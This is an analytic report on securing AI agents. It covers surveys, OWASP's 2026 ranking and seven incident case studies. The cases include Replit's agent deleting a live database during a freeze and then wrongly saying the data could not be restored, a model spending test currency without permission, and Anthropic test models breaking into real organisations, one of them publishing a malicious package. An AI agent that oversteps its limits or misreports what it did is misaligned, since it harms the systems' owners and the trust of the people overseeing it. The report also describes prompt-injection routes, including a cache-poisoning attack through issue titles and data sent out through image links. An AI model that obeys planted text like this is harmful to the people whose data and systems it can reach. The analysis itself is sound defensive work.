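Two other figures measure different controls and should not be read as rates of filter use. The 66% with "clear guardrails" in the Cloud Security Alliance survey refers to agents' boundaries. Kiteworks' 28% refers to policies that block sensitive data from entering unapproved AI tools. Such a policy would stop an employee from pasting a contract into a chatbot but would not inspect an email that triggers an agent. None of the published figures separates filters on typed messages from filters on emails, documents or tool results.

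Messages between agents get almost as little attention. According to nocode.tech, 24% of organisations in Gravitee's survey have full visibility into communication between agents. An organisation can see messages without having a check that can refuse them, so the share with such checks could be even lower. Quinn reports that one financial firm in the survey found its agents sharing passwords to reach internal tools.

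The table lines up the rates by kind of safeguard. Except where noted, they are shares of organisations.

| Safeguard | Reported rates |
|---|---|
| Filters | No direct figure; 51% use OpenAI's guardrails (VentureBeat) |
| Inventory | 47% lack an automated, central one (EMA) |
| Separate identities | 54.5% require and enforce them (EMA); 32% say every agent has one, though some of these also report sharing (VentureBeat); 22% treat agents as independent identities (Quinn) |
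| Narrow permissions | 49% enforce defined permissions (VentureBeat); 33% limit new agents to what the task needs (EMA); 26% enforce task and data limits (Kiteworks) |
| Sandbox for the riskiest agents | 30% (VentureBeat) |
| Approval steps | 53% for higher-risk actions and another 24% for most tasks (Cloud Security Alliance); 30% before access to high-risk data (Kiteworks) |
| Monitoring and logs | 47% of agents (Quinn); 47% observe agent activity (VentureBeat); 33% send AI access logs to a central security system (Kiteworks); 16% monitor continuously (Simko) |
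| Stopping an agent | 32% contain it automatically within minutes (EMA); 21% have a single stop control (Kiteworks) |
| Checks on inter-agent messages | No direct figure; 24% have full visibility (nocode.tech) |

Comparisons within one survey are more reliable than comparisons between surveys, because the same people answered each question. Small differences within a survey still mean little, so Kiteworks' 28% and 26% are effectively the same. The gap between VentureBeat's 49% for permissions and 30% for sandboxes is probably real among its respondents.

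### Common safeguards are not necessarily the first ones

These surveys record which safeguards a company had on the day it answered, not when it installed each one. If a hundred companies all keep logs and thirty of them also use sandboxes, logs are more common, but those thirty may have built their sandboxes first. A safeguard can also be common because it comes free with a platform or because it suits nearly every agent. Checks on messages between agents, for example, will be rare as long as many companies run agents that don't communicate with each other.

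*Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities still can't contain* reports another VentureBeat survey, in which 65% of respondents enforced permissions, 18% isolated high-risk agents and 8% did both. More than half of those that isolated agents therefore did not enforce permissions, which suggests that companies don't all set permissions first and add isolation later. However, some respondents may have ticked only the answer that described them best.

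Questions about plans come closer to showing the order in which organisations secure agents. Asked about priorities, 29% of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents chose risk management, 28% monitoring and 19% permission control. In VentureBeat's June survey, 59% intended to adopt, add or replace an agent-security product within a year, but only 12% were considering a product for agent identities. The proportion considering an identity product was about the same among companies that shared credentials and had already had an incident. Companies may plan to fix identity problems with tools they already own, so purchase plans are an imperfect guide to the work they intend to do.

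Experts seem to give permissions a higher priority. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists ranked work that could improve AI security, and permission frameworks for agents came third in importance. But they ranked what the whole field should develop, not what a company should install first. One author co-founded a business that sells oversight tools for agents.

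### What counts as an incident

Reported incident rates range from 47% to 98%, largely because the surveys count different things. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), which the vendor Rubrik supported, found that 98% of organisations had experienced a "disruptive" incident related to agents. Gravitee asked whether firms had "experienced or suspected" a security or privacy incident involving an AI agent in the past year, and 88% said yes. A yes could mean only that a manager once suspected an agent had seen the wrong file.

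Even surveys by the same research body differ. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey for Token Security, 65% reported an incident. A few months earlier, 47% of 445 respondents did in its *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which the security vendor Zenity paid for. In that earlier survey, 53% said agents had exceeded their permissions and 8% said agents never did. Zenity's chief executive described such violations as routine for nine in ten organisations, apparently counting everyone who did not answer "never".

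The rates fall sharply when near misses are excluded. EMA's figure of 65% consists of 29% that reported a measurable impact and 36% that caught the problem before it had one. VentureBeat's 54% consists of 18% with a confirmed incident and 36% with a near miss. So perhaps a fifth to a third of these organisations have had what they consider a real incident, and the figures don't show how severe it was.

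1Password, a password-management company, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies, according to Kiteworks. Among the developers, 47% said an agent had done something unintended because it followed instructions hidden in material it read, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. A filter on typed messages would not inspect any of this material. But the developers may have counted harmless mistakes and deliberate tests, so 47% is not the rate of successful attacks.

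### Broad permissions and reported incidents

The strongest survey evidence for narrow permissions comes from Teleport (2026), a vendor of identity and access controls. It surveyed 205 senior infrastructure and security leaders in December 2025. Organisations that gave AI systems excessive permissions reported a 76% incident rate, against 17% for those that limited AI to the privileges needed for the task. The overall rate, which includes strongly suspected incidents, was 59%. If the two groups make up the whole sample, about 60 organisations had narrow permissions, and chance alone is very unlikely to explain such a large difference.

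Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that Teleport's survey defined AI in infrastructure to include compliance automation, incident detection and communication between machines, as well as agents.

VentureBeat found a similar but weaker pattern for shared credentials. Of the 74 companies with some credential sharing, 47 had an incident or near miss, compared with 9 of the 22 where every agent had its own identity. The difference is 23 percentage points, but it could be due to chance, because a rough 95% interval runs from about zero to 46 points.

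There are good reasons to think that narrow permissions do prevent incidents. An agent that can't change bank details can't be tricked into changing them. But several other differences between companies could produce the same pattern:

- **More use of agents.** A company with agents in twenty systems grants more access, and also has more chances for something to go wrong. In VentureBeat's survey, companies with more than 1,000 employees reported more incidents and near misses than smaller ones (63% against 49%) and isolated their riskiest agents less often (20% against 35%).
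- **Closer inspection.** A security team that audits its agents may find both excessive permissions and past incidents. A team that never looks may report neither.
- **Hindsight.** After an incident, investigators often discover that the agent had more access than it needed. Before the incident, the same company might have described its permissions as narrow.
- **General security practice.** Companies that limit permissions carefully may also test agents more thoroughly and assign them simpler tasks.

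Teleport reports that the breadth of access predicted incidents better than organisational maturity or the sophistication of the AI. This makes general security practice a less likely explanation for the link between access and incidents, but it doesn't rule out the number of agents or how closely companies inspect them. The results support giving narrow permissions a high priority, but they don't show that a company would cut its incidents by three-quarters by narrowing broad permissions. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to follow the same companies before and after the change, with a fixed definition of an incident.

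## What counts of incidents say about the largest risks

Surveys depend on what respondents know and are willing to report. Risks can also be ranked using public records of incidents, which OWASP first used in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*. The list covers software built on large language models (LLMs), including chatbots and agents. It supports giving high priority to limits on what agents can do. It provides much weaker support for putting filters first, and almost no evidence about inter-agent messages or autonomous triggers.

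### How OWASP made its ranking

OWASP published the list on 4 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. ReversingLabs, a software-security company, reports that for this edition OWASP gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. OWASP built classifiers to read the records and found that 6,639 had enough detail to categorise.

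The other 1,075 records, about 14%, could not be sorted. Leaving them out may have biased the result if some kinds of failure tend to produce vaguer reports. For example, a company might know that its agent paid the wrong supplier but not why.

Practitioners' votes carry three-quarters of the weight in the final ranking and incidents carry one-quarter. The project leaders didn't want a single noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. The table gives the new order alongside the 2025 ranks, both taken from Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

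| 2026 rank | Category | What can go wrong | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals confidential data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A compromised model, dataset or software component causes harm | 3 |
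| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the data that shapes the model's behaviour | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or exhausts resources | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | People or software act on a wrong answer | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Outsiders extract prompts or tool descriptions meant to stay hidden | 7, under a narrower name |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search index leak or corrupt what the model retrieves | 8 |
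| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 |

Unbounded consumption rose four places in the OWASP ranking and excessive agency rose three, although Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes excessive agency as the biggest climb. Both rises fit the spread of agents. Eilon Cohen of the vendor Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, each of which may cost money. A cap on spending or on the number of tool calls can prevent this, but a filter won't if it finds nothing wrong with the request.

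Improper output handling fell five places, the largest drop on the list. It is still dangerous for the invoice system to run a database command written by the accounts assistant without checking it first. OWASP also widened the category this year to include cases such as programs that automatically fetch a link in the model's output. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the category fell because others had become more urgent. The drop is therefore a poor reason to remove a check that a company already has.

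### How much depends on the weighting

The 75/25 split can decide which of two risks ranks higher. In an example with invented scores out of ten, practitioners worry a great deal about category A, which rarely appears in the incident record, and less about category B, which appears often.

| Category | Vote | Incidents | Score at 75/25 | Score at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5 | 2 | 7.6 | 5.75 |
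| B | 6.5 | 9 | 7.1 | 7.75 |

With 75% of the weight on votes and 25% on incidents, A's score is 0.75 × 9.5 + 0.25 × 2, or about 7.6, and A wins. With equal weights, B wins comfortably. The two tie when votes carry 70% of the weight, so a small change in the split would reverse the order. At 75/25, a one-point lead in the vote offsets a three-point lead in incidents, so B would have to lead by more than nine points in incidents to overcome A's three-point lead in the vote.

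Prompt injection resembles category A. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, so it ranks first because of the vote and the weight OWASP gave the vote. Misinformation resembles category B. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom even though it was near the top on incidents, which moved it up only two places because they counted for a quarter of the ranking.

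The rank of excessive agency depends less on the weighting, because it ranks high in both votes and incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity said in OWASP's September announcement that votes and incidents agree most clearly on this risk. In Citadelo's slightly different account of the document, OWASP is most confident in the rank of sensitive information disclosure, where votes and incidents agree fully. Both categories would probably stay near the top under other reasonable weights.

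Votes are worth counting because a security engineer may have seen private incidents and near misses that never reached a public database. But Patel points out that votes reflect what practitioners worry about and focus on. Prompt injection has topped the list in three successive editions, and people may vote for it partly because they learned some of the subject from earlier editions.

### What the records count

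A vulnerability database lists disclosed flaws, sometimes before any attacker has used them. One entry could correspond to no attacks or to thousands, so "7,714 incidents" is a misleading description of a collection that draws on such databases.

Guilherme Jr's public dataset, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026), uses "incident" broadly. It counts real breaches, disclosed vulnerabilities, attacks that researchers demonstrated, and findings by teams hired to attack a system. It also has one entry for each test in garak, a scanner that looks for weaknesses in language models. An announcement of the dataset puts its size at 7,725 entries, which is close to OWASP's total, but the similar size doesn't show that they are the same collection. The dataset labels each entry by type, so a user can separate real-world events from research.

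The counts also don't account for how many agents are in use. If agents with broad permissions cause twice as many incidents as last year, they may have become riskier, or companies may be running twice as many of them. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, another vendor, told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, and that agents had become the norm by 2026. Some of the rise of excessive agency may reflect this growth. For an individual company, the risk from each agent it runs matters more than the total across the industry.

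Counts of misinformation also need care, because a database of AI harms may include many cases in which a chatbot misled a reader and no agent acted. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* still concludes from the incident record that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. That doesn't follow, because the ranking is based on how often failures appear in the record, not what they cost.

Still, the gap between votes and incidents on misinformation is a useful warning for companies with agents. Invicti describes a code-review assistant that files a critical ticket for a security flaw it invented, and an engineer loses three hours to it. If the accounts assistant invents an overdue invoice, a prompt-injection filter has no attack to detect. A rule that payments must match an approved invoice would stop the error whatever its cause.

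### A smaller count by hand

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) offers a check on OWASP's automated sorting. The researchers collected 295 security advisories (public notices of software flaws) that mentioned LLM-related components and appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. They drew a random sample of 100 from the advisories about relevant software. Two researchers independently labelled each one with one or more of OWASP's 2025 categories, then settled their disagreements.

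Supply chain appeared in 44 of the 100 advisories, excessive agency in 20 and prompt injection in 18. The sample is too small for the difference between 20 and 18 to be meaningful. The choice of source probably explains much of supply chain's clear lead, since these advisories mostly concern packages that other developers install in their own products.

Prompt injection therefore ranked third in this sample but fell outside the top ten in OWASP's incident data. This contrast shows that the apparent size of the problem depends heavily on which records researchers choose and how they label them. It doesn't prove that OWASP's classifiers made mistakes, because the two collections differ in several ways.

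Counts from vulnerability databases probably also miss many cases of excessive agency. An advisory describes a flaw in software that many people use. If a company gives its own accounts assistant far too much access to the payment system, no advisory will appear, because the software works as its maker intended.

### Why the record contains so few prompt injections

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defence effect". It argues that teams work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases and the count understates the risk. This is plausible, since an attack that a safeguard stops usually leaves nothing to report. But the same argument could explain away any low count. Testing it would require other evidence, such as how many injection attempts companies block and how often attacks succeed where defences are weak.

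Sensitive information disclosure fits OWASP's explanation poorly. Companies have worked for years to prevent data leaks, yet the category ranks high on incidents. This may be because leaks are easier to notice and privacy laws often require companies to report them.

It is also unclear which defences would explain the low count. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is now commonly seen as unavoidable, and that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If he is right, better detection can't be the whole reason.

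Narrow permissions may partly explain the low count of incidents. Dave Hayes of the vendor FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that limiting an agent's access can reduce a breach to something as minor as a log entry, because a fooled agent can then get at very little data. A log entry inside one company never reaches a public database. Invicti reads the low count as a sign that defences are working, but even if they are, the count can't show whether filters or permissions are responsible.

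At least four other things could explain the same low count. One is that victims don't recognise the attack. If a forged email makes the accounts assistant pay a false supplier, the company sees an ordinary payment by an authorised agent. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) note that the manipulated text may exist only briefly and be gone after the incident. In the 1Password survey described earlier, 47% of developers said an agent had followed hidden instructions, which suggests that some cases never become public.

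Reports may also record the damage but not how the attacker got in. Shifat and colleagues found direct evidence of this in GitHub's advisories, which have no field for whether a language model was involved. For example, a flaw in the spacy-llm package let attackers run their own code. The official label correctly classifies the flaw as code injection but omits the route through prompt templates and model-generated text.

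Their labels show how easily a count could understate prompt injection. Of the 18 advisories with that label, 10 were also labeled improper output handling, 10 excessive agency, and 7 both, so 13 had at least one of these other labels. A classifier that could choose only one label for each record might put all 13 in the other categories, leaving five under prompt injection. Whether this happened in OWASP's count depends on how its classifiers treated records with several causes.

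European law could add to this bias. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that only harm triggers this duty, so if an attacker takes over an agent but causes none of the listed harms, the provider doesn't have to report it under that article. Another European reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, but Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, describes it as aimed at something else.

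A third explanation is that vulnerability databases work best for flaws that a maker can fix in a specific product. They list some prompt injection flaws, including one in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. But language models in general are vulnerable to prompt injection, and nobody publishes a new entry each time a company connects one to a mailbox.

Finally, attackers may have easier methods. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software components to sophisticated attacks on a model. Those studies predate much of the use of agents, and hiding a sentence in an email takes little sophistication. This explanation may therefore weaken as more companies let agents act on their email.

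Several of these explanations could be true at once. The one with the best direct evidence is that reports omit how attackers got in, because people who read the advisories found prompt injection that the official labels did not record. None of this justifies ignoring prompt injection because the count is low, or shows that filters are keeping the count low.

### The way in and the damage

A ranking makes prompt injection and excessive agency look like separate risks that compete for the same budget, but they are often parts of one event. Citadelo gives the example of a tool that summarises email. It needs only to read the user's messages. Suppose its maker also lets it send mail, and an attacker hides an instruction in a message that it reads. The harm then depends on three decisions about the tool:

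- If it can send mail at all, the attacker can make it send a message.
- If it acts under its own broad permissions instead of the user's, the message can go out in any user's name.
- If nobody has to confirm the message, it goes out before a person can stop it.

The hostile text is the same in every case. If the tool could not send messages, the attacker could not use it to email anyone, but could still corrupt the summary, which might mislead its reader.

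Restricting an agent's permissions also limits harm that involves no attack. OWASP's definition of excessive agency, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, includes damaging actions that follow unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs. A limit on what the accounts assistant can pay would therefore reduce losses from both prompt injection and misinformation, which is a strong reason to set it early, even though prompt injection ranks two places higher than excessive agency.

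Prompt injection's top rank is an even weaker reason to start with a filter on typed messages. Citadelo includes malicious files and web pages in the category along with direct user input, so the rank doesn't show how much hostile text arrives by each route. OWASP's own advice is to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's defences, and to restrict what the model can do. Citadelo concludes that companies should keep their filters but give them lower priority.

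Hayes would also spend less on hardening a model's inputs and more on limiting its reach. He works for a company that sells identity and access software, so this advice suits its business. The advice also goes further than the data, because incident counts show what went wrong but don't compare companies that limited their agents with companies that didn't. The case for limiting agents' reach rests more on how agents work than on OWASP's 6,639 classified records.

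Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagrees with the emphasis on limits. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough agency to find and fix its own security gaps, and that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it is new on every run. He wants companies to detect failures quickly, find the cause and let the system adapt.

Fast feedback would help, particularly where a company can reverse the damage. An agent that repairs software may also need broad access, and access that its task requires isn't excessive. But feedback comes too late for the first fraudulent payment if the bank can't recover the money. A rule that the accounts assistant may pay only suppliers on record works however the assistant arrived at the payment, so nobody has to predict its behaviour.

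### Messages between agents and autonomous triggers

None of OWASP's ten categories is specific to messages between agents or to autonomous triggers. If an email containing a hidden instruction starts the accounts assistant and misleads it, the event counts as prompt injection, just as it would if a clerk had typed the same text. So even a complete record of incidents, sorted into these categories, could not show how many began without a person or passed from one agent to another.

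OWASP first published a separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers the model as a component in an application, while the agentic list applies once the model can act, with tools, memory and effects on other systems. The accounts assistant falls under the agentic list, though OWASP says that neither list is complete alone. The ranking that uses the 7,714 records is for LLM applications, so a company shouldn't treat it as a ranking of risks for agents.

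The underlying reports are a more basic problem. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on input from 23 experts in universities and industry, found no standard for reporting security incidents that involve agents. They propose recording, among other things:

- the chain of delegation, back to the person or agent that started the task
- every message that agents exchanged during the run
- which agents the design included and which ones took part
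- how much autonomy the design allowed and how much the agent used
- the tools it called, with the details of each request and response

Suppose a company reports that it paid £40,000 to a false supplier after someone changed the supplier's bank details. With the delegation chain, an investigator could see that an email started the run, that no person was involved, and that the accounts assistant asked the payments agent to pay. Without it, the investigator might classify the case as ordinary invoice fraud. The difference between designed and actual autonomy also matters. For example, a company may require a clerk to approve each payment, but in practice the clerk approves a hundred at once.

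Existing datasets and laws don't fill this gap. Guilherme Jr's main fields for each incident include the attack method, the affected product and the impact, but not what started the agent or which agents exchanged messages. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't prescribe fields for tool calls, memory or delegation, and that six months may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually.

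More detailed reports could expose personal data or trade secrets, and fear of exposure may lead companies to report less. An attacker who knows the reporting scheme could also design an attack that doesn't show up in it. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest protecting privacy by using broad categories instead of narrative text. Two such fields would be enough to answer much of the question here. One would record whether a person, an email, a schedule or another agent started the run, and the other would record whether the harmful instruction passed between agents. Reports of near misses would also help, because OWASP's defence effect lacks evidence from attacks that a safeguard stopped.

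For now, the absence of inter-agent messages and autonomous triggers from the rankings is not evidence of how large those risks are. A company can learn more from its own logs, which may show how many of the accounts assistant's runs start with an outside email and how many pass a task to the payments agent.

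## What individual incidents show about which safeguard was missing

Incident databases rarely record how a harmful instruction reached an agent, but detailed accounts of single cases often do. In each of the seven cases below, the safeguard that could have stopped the harm earliest was a limit on what the agent or the systems around it had authority to do. A filter on users' messages or agents' replies could have made a difference in at most four cases, two of which were security tests whose organisers had deliberately switched such filters off.

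These seven cases were chosen because they have clear lessons and began in different ways, so they don't show how common each kind of incident is. The selection also makes filters look less effective than they are, since an attack that a filter stops rarely becomes news. Identifying the earliest missing safeguard takes some hindsight, because it is easier to see which permission an agent should not have had after a database has disappeared.

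OWASP's quarterly incident round-ups are also selections. OWASP (2025) said its list for the second quarter of 2025 mixed documented exploits with research that uncovered vulnerabilities. The early 2026 edition covered eight incidents, according to Claw Times, and OWASP chose six for the second quarter to show how ordinary inputs or delegated access can expose a system. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes one of the most significant cases in the early 2026 edition, a breach of Mexican government agencies by attackers who used Claude and ChatGPT to automate parts of their work. The AI was the attackers' tool, so the case reveals little about how to secure one's own agents, and the seven cases below include none like it.

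### Cline's issue-handling agent

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to give a first response to the bug reports and questions ("issues") that people file on the project's GitHub page. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan), showed how an outsider could use this agent to take over Cline's releases.

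The entry point was an autonomous trigger. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, with no request from a maintainer, and the issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt.

The agent could run commands, edit files and browse the web. The maintainers had restricted its GitHub access token, and the only secret it could read directly was a key for the Claude service. But its workflow shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs, with the nightly job that published test versions of Cline. An attacker who could run commands through the agent could plant files in the cache and, once the nightly job loaded them, use them to steal the publishing credentials. Those credentials also worked for Cline's ordinary releases.

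Khan tested the first step on a copy of the project, and Claude ran the planted command every time. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried three more times to reach Cline, and published the details on 9 February. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the maintainers merged a fix about 30 minutes later.

A real attack followed the researcher's demonstration. On 17 February somebody used a Cline publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed an AI agent called OpenClaw on developers' machines. The Hacker News (2026) reported that developers downloaded this version about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours it was available. A researcher at the security company Endor Labs rated the overall impact as low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service.

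Cline's maintainers tried to cut off access on 9 February by replacing their credentials, but they deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that the stolen credentials still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked every old token. It corrected this only after the unauthorised release.

The token was probably stolen through the agent, but this has not been proven. The Hacker News treats the February release as the attack Khan had described, while SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Circumstantial evidence points to the agent. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that an attacker opened and closed test issues on 31 January, and Khan found that the nightly job began failing that day in a way typical of a poisoned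 cache.

Removing the agent's ability to run commands and edit files, as Khan recommended, would have been the earliest effective safeguard. An agent that sorts issues needs to read them and post replies. David C's rule is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. This leads to the same result, since a stranger who files an issue can't run commands on the project's build system.

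There were no user messages here for a filter to inspect, and a filter on the agent's reply to the issue would have run after the damage was done. A filter at the trigger might have caught a crude attempt, but Khan's test title looked like a routine error message with a setup instruction.

The maintainers had limited the agent's token but missed the indirect route through the cache. A company that reviews an agent's permissions therefore also needs to check which other systems read the files the agent can write, and what those systems are allowed to do.

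### EchoLeak and ServiceNow: text planted where an agent will read it

EchoLeak was an attack that researchers demonstrated against Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a person's email, files and chats. IOActive's *IOA State of AI H2 2026* (2026) lists it as CVE-2025-32711, its identifier in the public register of software flaws. The company Aim Security published the attack in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw, and Microsoft said no customers were affected.

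The instruction arrived in an ordinary email from outside the organisation, which the recipient didn't have to open. When the recipient later asked Copilot an unrelated, harmless question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents that seemed relevant.

Copilot had wide permission to read but no obvious permission to send anything to the attacker. The researchers got around this by using hidden text to make Copilot include an image link in its reply, with confidential information in the link's address. The user's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the information out of the company without the user clicking anything.

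Microsoft had filters on both incoming content and Copilot's replies. The first was a classifier that looked for injected instructions, and the researchers avoided it by wording the email as if it were addressed to a human reader. The second removed external links but missed a less common way of writing them. The browser also had a list of permitted addresses, so the researchers sent the request through a Microsoft service on the list.

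Keeping outside email away from confidential files would have stopped the attack earliest, but it would also have made Copilot much less useful, because people want to ask about their customers' emails. A more practical safeguard would have been a fixed rule that stopped the display software from automatically loading anything from a link the model wrote. Such a rule doesn't have to recognise hostile text or every way of writing a link.

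EchoLeak involved only one assistant. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni published a demonstration against ServiceNow that involved a handover between agents. Many companies use ServiceNow's software for IT support and other internal requests.

In an attack that AppOmni demonstrated, a user with few privileges planted an instruction in a text field of a support record. A colleague with more privileges later made a routine request for an agent to deal with the record. The agent read the planted instruction and called a second, more capable agent to carry it out. Both agents acted with the colleague's permissions, so the second could read and change records that were closed to the first user. AppOmni also showed that the agents could send data out by email.

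ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during the attack, which relied on default settings that put agents in the same team and let them find one another. ServiceNow said this was intended behaviour and clarified its documentation.

The earliest safeguard that would have worked was separating the agents, so that an agent that reads text from any employee could not call one with power over sensitive records. For companies that need that connection, AppOmni recommended a supervised mode in which a person approves the powerful agent's actions. As with the accounts assistant and the payments agent, authentication would not have helped, because the request did come from the first agent.

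### The poisoned contribution to Amazon Q

In July 2025 an attacker placed an instruction for Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding agent, inside the agent's own software. The attacker targeted its extension for a popular code editor, which had almost a million installations. The attacker submitted a contribution to the extension's public code and, according to Amazon's security notice, exploited an access token with excessive permissions in the system that builds the software. This let the attacker add code that Amazon automatically included in a release.

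The added code instructed the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The assistant could run commands on a developer's computer and could often use the developer's cloud credentials. The code also started the assistant in a mode that let it use every tool without asking for confirmation.

Amazon distributed the release, but a syntax error kept the code from running, and the company reported no harm to customers' resources. It was a real attack, and the lack of known damage was mostly luck, though the attacker told the news site 404 Media that the payload was deliberately defective and meant as a warning.

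A build system token with narrower permissions would have stopped the attack earliest, before any customer received the code. That is an ordinary software security measure and has little to do with AI. Having a person review the changes before release would have provided a second chance to stop the attack.

Amazon Q already had a confirmation step on the user's machine, but whatever program started the agent could turn it off. An approval step protects against hostile software only if that software can't disable it. For instance, the company's administrators could enforce the setting, or the cloud service could require a separate confirmation for large deletions.

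A filter on user messages might have worked in this case. The hostile code put its instruction to the agent where a developer's typed request would normally go, and a demand to wipe a computer is fairly easy to recognise. The filter would have acted late, though, because the code was already running on the user's machine and could have deleted files without the agent's help.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

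In July 2025, Replit's agent, which builds software from written requests, deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was using it to build. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. No attacker was involved, and the agent ran the commands after Lemkin had declared a freeze and repeatedly told it not to make changes.

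The error came from the agent's own choice of action. The agent had permission to change the live database, and nothing outside the model enforced the freeze. Lemkin's instruction was only text in the model's context, and the model could fail to follow it.

The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it by rolling the database back. An owner who had believed the agent might have given up, so anyone responding to a failure shouldn't rely on the account of the agent that caused it.

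Keeping the agent's working copy separate from the live database would have stopped the deletion earliest. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced automatic separation of the two, and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. Both are authority limits. Requiring a person to approve any destructive command would also have prevented the loss, provided the person saw which database the command would affect.

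Filtering Lemkin's messages or the agent's replies could not have prevented the deletion, because Lemkin's messages were legitimate and the agent's misleading reply came after the data was gone.

Two accounts from autumn 2026 describe other failures, in which agents spent resources they should not have. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a loss that a hard spending cap could have limited. *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers seven incidents that OpenAI disclosed. In one, a research model spent somebody else's test currency to deploy a program on a blockchain. Test currency has no real value, but an agent that can spend it without permission could do the same with real money if it had access to any.

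### Anthropic's security tests that reached real organisations

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can hack. In a typical exercise, the model receives a fictional story and has to break into a target machine to retrieve secret information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models broke into the real systems of three organisations during such exercises. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and none of the four involved an attacker.

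The error was in the test set-up. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside partner which provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and neither noticed. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

The models had instructions to attack, open internet access and hacking tools. They ran without the usual classifiers against hacking because the purpose was to measure what they could do. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

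What the models did with this access varied:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Over four runs it extracted credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and deleted records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store from which most Python software is installed. It stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into that company's database.
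- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one organisation's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In the first three incidents, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found them only after OpenAI's disclosure of a similar incident led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Its records were good enough to reconstruct what had happened, but it reviewed them months too late to stop the intrusions.

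Network isolation would have stopped all four incidents earliest, and Anthropic believes they would not have occurred if the machines had been isolated as intended. The company thought the machines were isolated but lacked a check that the isolation worked. Trying to load an outside web page from the test machine before the model started could have exposed the error.

Clearer instructions would have been less dependable. Anthropic suggested in July that a prompt explaining which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. It later reran the models from points in the original runs with edited evidence, and the results were less encouraging. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. But Mythos 5 generally continued as the evidence that its surroundings were real became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence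 was unambiguous.

Anthropic first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It later concluded that the models had also read the evidence in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly. Under either explanation, a working network block would have prevented the harm.

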